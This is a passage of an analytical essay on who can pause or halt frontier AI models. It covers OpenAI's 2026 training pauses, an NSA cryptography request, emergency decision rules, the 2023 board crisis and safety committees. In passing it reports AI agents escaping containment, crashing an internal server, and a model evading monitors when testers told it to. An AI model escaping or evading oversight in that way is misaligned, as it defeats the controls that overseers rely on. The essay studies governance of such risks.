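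On 7 August, the day of that finding, OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools, rather than only during training and tests, as before. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company was promising to release Astra soon but to limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

Resuming training went less well than pausing it. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI had to improve its security again after another escape in September, because the August upgrades had proved insufficient. Competition may have forced the company to resume by a particular date, but the danger itself had not. More time does not by itself guarantee a better decision if the people who make the repairs also judge whether they are sufficient.

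OpenAI had handled an earlier restart more gradually. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks behaved in ways that existing tests had missed. The company paused employees' access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions. It then restored limited access.

### A request to stop code-breaking research

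In December 2026, the question was whether to pause research because of what people might do with the results. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies had told the National Security Agency (NSA) that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The NSA both breaks codes and protects US government communications. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

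The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in recent weeks to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but could not establish whether every company had complied. Barrett (2026) wrote in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that by 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports and denying that it was slowing AI.

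OpenAI and Anthropic responded jointly on 5 December, confirming that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

If the reports of a request are right, the NSA and a few companies acted as a small crisis committee without a voting rule, in which the agency could make requests and each company could apparently refuse. Because the two companies had made their discoveries independently, a pause by one would have achieved little without the other. Having so few participants made a joint response easier and kept the matter secret for months.

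The same secrecy makes the decision hard to judge. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies and officials agreed quickly or spent the summer and autumn arguing. A pause might have kept an attack out of criminals' hands, but it might also have delayed finding out which systems most urgently needed replacing. VandeHei praised the government's handling as "smart, proactive thinking" but also compared the NSA's hidden role in checking unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime. A later review by people with access to the findings could show which description is fairer.

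### Four ways to organise an emergency

The simplest fast arrangement is standing delegation, in which one person or agency can act at once and others review the decision later. In July 2026, for example, members of both parties in Congress proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). Delegation suits decisions to stop something better than irreversible ones, because a later review can undo a needless shutdown but could not have recalled the nuclear torpedo on the submarine B-59 had it been fired.

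A small crisis committee takes longer to decide than one person but can correct one member's mistake. A full committee, such as a company's whole board, can correct more mistakes but may need a day to meet. People can instead agree on a trigger in advance. OpenAI's rule is close to this. Staff should pause a flagged activity unless they can clear it within 30 minutes, so if they are still unsure, the activity stops without anyone having to persuade the others.

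Suppose a real incident does one unit of harm per hour and lasts 48 hours if the decision-makers let it continue. Each person judges an alarm correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, and committees decide by majority. An on-call engineer decides in ten minutes, a crisis committee of three in an hour, and a board of nine in a day.

| Arrangement | Chance of letting a real danger continue | Average harm from a real incident |
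|---|---|---|
| Engineer on call | 20% | 9.7 |
| Crisis committee of three | 10% | 5.9 |
| Board of nine | 2% | 24.5 |
| Automatic halt, then the committee of three decides whether to resume | 10% | 5.0 |
| Automatic halt, then the board decides whether to resume | 2% | 0.9 |

The board makes the fewest mistakes, but without an automatic halt it does the worst overall, because the harm continues while its members meet. Adding the halt makes it do the best, because the board then only has to decide whether to restart, which is less urgent than deciding whether to stop.

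The main drawback of halting work at every alarm is the time lost to false ones. If nine alarms in ten are false and each halts work until the decision-makers have met, the company loses nine days of work per real incident by waiting for the board, compared with nine hours for the committee. On these figures, waiting for the board is worthwhile only if an hour of harm is about 50 times as bad as an hour of lost work. A company could lose less time by letting the committee dismiss obvious false alarms and send only the doubtful ones to the board. For longer halts, it could require a larger majority at each renewal, as in Ackerman's escalator.

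The committee's advantage over the engineer would also shrink if its members' errors were correlated. And a trigger works only for dangers that somebody foresaw. After the August pause, OpenAI decided that its safety policy needed to cover more of the training process. An engineer with standing authority can respond to a danger that no rule mentions, so a company needs both the trigger and the engineer.

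Automatic halts are less useful when stopping a model is dangerous, as it could be if the model guards hospital networks. A small committee may be the better choice there, since it can decide within an hour whether stopping the model or leaving it running is more dangerous. The committee could also limit the model to its defensive work instead of turning it off.

The calculation also assumes that the automatic halt works. If it failed one time in four and nobody noticed until the board met, the average harm would rise from 0.9 to 6.8, which is more than if the committee of three made the decision. After an alarm, somebody on duty should therefore check that the run has stopped, and be able to stop it by hand without asking permission.

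## Do formal powers to stop a model hold in practice?

A legal right to stop a model may not be enough, because a stop lasts only if the people who ordered it can withstand pressure from those who want to continue. A chief executive could, for example, restart a run that an engineer had stopped. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive in November 2023, but they had to take him back within five days. OpenAI and Anthropic have since built new checks on their leaders, but neither company's checks have faced a public dispute of that size.

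### Five days in November 2023

At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit business. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the business but had no vote on who ran it. The nonprofit's board had six members: Altman, Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Any four of them could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's agreement.

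On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that day. Microsoft heard the news only just before the public did.

Investors spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. The board instead appointed its second interim chief executive in three days. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis had put that deal in doubt. Sutskever also signed the letter, and wrote that he regretted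 his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Microsoft supported his reinstatement (Fortune, 2024). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him.

The directors could legally have refused to give way. But they would have kept control of a company with almost no staff, while its former employees built similar models at Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Refusing would probably not have slowed AI development much.

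### A breakdown in trust

The law firm WilmerHale finished its review of the dismissal in March 2024 and blamed a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about AI safety, as Stokel-Walker notes. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the old board had acted within its powers but had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company, and it had given Altman no chance to respond to its concerns. The review's conclusions deserve some caution because OpenAI published only the summary, and the new directors who oversaw the review had joined the board in the deal that restored Altman.

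Toner's account broadly agrees with the review. Her testimony came out in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour. Toner had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, which did not surprise her because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things".

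Trust and safety are hard to separate here, because directors who doubt the chief executive's word must also doubt what he tells them about safety tests. But the directors were not trying to block a release, so the episode cannot show whether a board could stop a dangerous model. It is much better evidence that the power to dismiss a chief executive is weak when staff and investors side with him and the staff have jobs available elsewhere.

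The board also weakened its position by explaining so little. More employees might have supported it if, for example, it had published evidence that Altman had concealed a failed safety test.

### A GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had already tried sharing control over releases. Their joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve any model above a certain capability level, such as GPT-4, before either company deployed it.

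Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified at the Musk trial that Microsoft had bypassed this rule. Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had reviewed it, according to AIChief. Campbell did not think this model posed a large risk, but she said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that OpenAI's outside directors heard about the India test from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway.

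On paper, this was an "all must agree" rule with two companies. But Microsoft could run the model on its own servers, so in practice either company could release it alone. A multi-key arrangement might have prevented this if OpenAI had kept part of the key needed to run the model.

The joint board has no role in the decision rules OpenAI published in 2025 or in the agreement OpenAI made with California that year. If the board still meets, the two companies have not made clear what it can block.

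### Who decides at OpenAI now

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. Three groups have a say in a model's release.

| Who | Power over a release | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation | The chief executive or a delegate, for one-year terms |
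| Chief executive or a delegate | Decides whether to release the model | The company's board |
| Safety and Security Committee | Can require more safeguards or halt the release | The foundation's board |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's April 2025 policy on severe risks, the advisory group cannot delay a release by withholding its advice, because the leadership can decide without it. The chief executive therefore has sole control unless the committee or the board steps in.

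OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the committee more power, allowing it to halt a release even if the model meets all of the company's own safety thresholds. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, not shareholders' profits. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, obtained matching commitments, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

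OpenAI would find it hard to take this power away quietly. A dictator can stop calling his council's meetings, but OpenAI would be breaking a signed agreement with a state by doing so. It must tell the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

The memorandum is less clear about what happens if the committee does nothing. It refers both to a power to halt releases and to "an effective approval right" over the company's safety-related actions. Suppose the committee has five members and needs three votes to act. Two favour a release, two oppose it and one is away. Neither side has three votes, so the release goes ahead if the committee has to vote to halt it, but not if the committee has to approve it.

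OpenAI has not published the separate contract between the foundation and the company that defines the approval right. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of legal and AI policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, complained that OpenAI had also not explained which actions count as safety and security decisions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has referred in testimony to its "final review" of models, which suggests that the committee normally examines them before release.

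As of September 2026, OpenAI had not revised its *Preparedness Framework* since before the restructuring. It lets the board reverse the chief executive's decision but does not mention the committee's power to halt a release that meets every threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a shorter policy from May 2026 written to comply with Californian and European law, refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how the company makes release decisions.

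### Nine directors on both boards

The foundation's committee is supposed to check the company, but in early September 2026 all of the foundation's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Tsebelis's absorption rule applies, since a director who has supported a release at the company's meeting is unlikely to block it at the foundation's.

The memorandum required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation met this deadline in September by appointing Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021. He also joined the safety committee and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. After his appointment, nine of the eleven directors sat on both boards.

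Christiano looks like a more independent check than most new directors. He has warned that AI companies, including OpenAI, are not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters. That recusal should not limit his work on the committee.

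Altman left OpenAI's safety committee in September 2024 (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). A year later, Kolter's three colleagues on the committee also sat on the company's board, according to Fortune (2025). If those three are still members, they could outvote Kolter and Christiano three to two.

Six of the ten directors serving before Christiano joined also had business ties to OpenAI, by Not For Private Gain's count. D'Angelo, for instance, runs Quora, a major customer, and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with two seats, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

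Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The company's own chief compliance officer provides it, together with outside lawyers.

### Two formal delays

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said that nobody had resisted when the committee used its authority.

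This is the best evidence that the committee does more than advise. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. If the delays lasted a few days and cost little, we can't infer from the lack of resistance what would happen if the committee blocked a major product for three months.

The power to halt a release was also of little use in the Hugging Face incident, because the models were still in training and testing. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. According to Not For Private Gain, it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. The memorandum lets the committee oversee model development, and the committee's approval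 right may extend to training, but the memorandum explicitly lets it halt only releases.

The committee depends heavily on the people it oversees for information. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. About 200 people work on safety at the company, according to Lopatto and Field. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that under the restructuring the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role", which would be hard to sustain without staff.

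The release of Astra was a more direct test. On 7 August 2026, when OpenAI found that the model might have critical cyber capabilities, it said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released Astra 27 days later, the first of its models at the critical level. OpenAI had written in the *Preparedness Framework* that it expected to update the policy before any model reached that level, but it had not published an update when it announced at the start of September that Astra had done so.

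OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists new protections for Astra, including monitoring whenever outside customers run it with tools. It also reports that the model can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to. The overview does not mention the Safety and Security Committee, whose members may have approved the release after a thorough review, demanded some of those protections, or raised no objection. For future releases, OpenAI could make the committee's role clear by publishing its vote and any conditions it set.

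### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of ordinary shareholder votes, which lets them choose the other three. According to Anthropic's prospectus, Amodei sits on the board, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, chairs it.

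The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They have real power over the company's leadership but cannot veto releases. To stop a model, they would have to persuade the directors to act, or replace those directors with people who would overrule or dismiss the chief executive. If the trustees decide by majority, three of them could begin this process, but it might take weeks, and a company can release a model in a day.

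The trustees may still influence a release without acting, because a director who expects them to object has a reason to ask harder questions beforehand. But this works only if the trustees learn about the release in time and the directors believe they would act.

Kevin Frazier, who directs a law and AI programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus to leave such decisions to the board. Anthropic's safety policy has been more specific. Under the version it adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and had to share their decision with the board and the trust before going ahead. The trustees therefore got advance notice but had no right to refuse. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

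Anthropic's directors also have a different legal duty from OpenAI's. They must weigh profit against a public purpose even on safety questions, as is usual at a public benefit corporation. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form lets directors consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. The trust is meant to provide that accountability. Frazier called its reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees.

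Anthropic also judges for itself when it has crossed the thresholds in its safety policy. On 10 November, it declared that it had crossed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The same month METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, criticised the company's August risk report for understating how far research had already accelerated. METR had seen internal data, so it could form its own opinion. But it could do no more than publish its criticism, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

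### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have more conventional structures. Google DeepMind's safety framework, published in 2025, requires a governance body, such as an internal safety council, to accept the safety case before the company releases a model with certain dangerous capabilities. This resembles a veto, but the council members work for Google, and the founders of its parent company, Alphabet, hold about half of the shareholder votes.

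Zuckerberg controls Meta because he holds a majority of the shareholder votes. SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026, and Musk runs both. Neither man appears to answer to an outside body that could block a release he wanted.

On 29 September 2026, the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It includes outside assessments and oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. Vellante (2026), in *The AI control gap*, points out that it created no public authority with guaranteed access or penalties for companies that break their promises. A controlling owner can also vote the committee's members off the board. The new committees may find problems that managers have missed, but they would struggle to stop an owner who already knew about a problem and wanted to go ahead.

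### What a real veto needs

People with a veto need a source of information besides the person they may have to refuse. OpenAI's directors lacked one in 2023. Kolter has the right to attend the company's board meetings and to receive whatever its directors receive, but if managers withhold information from those directors, he will not get it either. His committee can also demand reports, but its members have to know what to ask for. A small staff with direct access to test results would help them more than another seat at board meetings.

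Outside evaluators could provide some of this information. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that outside evaluators cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. They would have more influence if they reported directly to a committee that could halt the release.

A veto holder also needs protection from dismissal. Toner's own seat was not secure before she voted to remove Altman. Brockman testified that he had supported removing her from the board, without specifying a reason, according to WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*. The memorandum confirmed Kolter as the committee's chair but set no fixed term and no limit on removing him. Fixed terms would protect committee members as they would key-holders, and early dismissal could require the attorney general's consent.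 But the company would then be stuck with any careless or obstructive member.

A model should stay unreleased by default. Committee members who are busy, divided or poorly informed will often do nothing, and their inaction should not count as permission. The Indian test suggests that a written rule may not be enough, so engineers should build the default into the release system. Software could block a new model's release until the committee had entered its approval.

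The hardest condition to meet is surviving a revolt by staff and investors. Halting a model is easier to defend than dismissing a chief executive because it threatens people's money and jobs much less. Suppose an employee has $2 million in unsold shares. If a month's delay cuts their value by 1 percent, she loses $20,000, and few people would resign over that. If dismissing a popular chief executive might halve their value, she could lose $1 million, and a rival's job offer becomes far more attractive. OpenAI's committee can therefore use its power to halt a model more easily than the old board could use its power to dismiss the chief executive, at least when the delay is short.

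A long halt could still cause a revolt, especially if a competitor was about to release a similar model. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which would give many more people a stake in the outcome. Not For Private Gain calls on the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will remain in force after the sale.

Governments are much harder to overthrow in this way. The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline was an emergency export control directive, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic's employees and investors could not dismiss the officials who gave it, and the staff could not have escaped the government by moving to another American company. Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the government wanted to be sure companies had adequate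 safeguards for such powerful models (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

But officials can meet this condition without meeting the others. They may know less about a model than its developer does, and a president can replace those who refuse to approve a release. A veto works only if the government wants to use it, and a company can lobby officials even if it cannot overthrow them.
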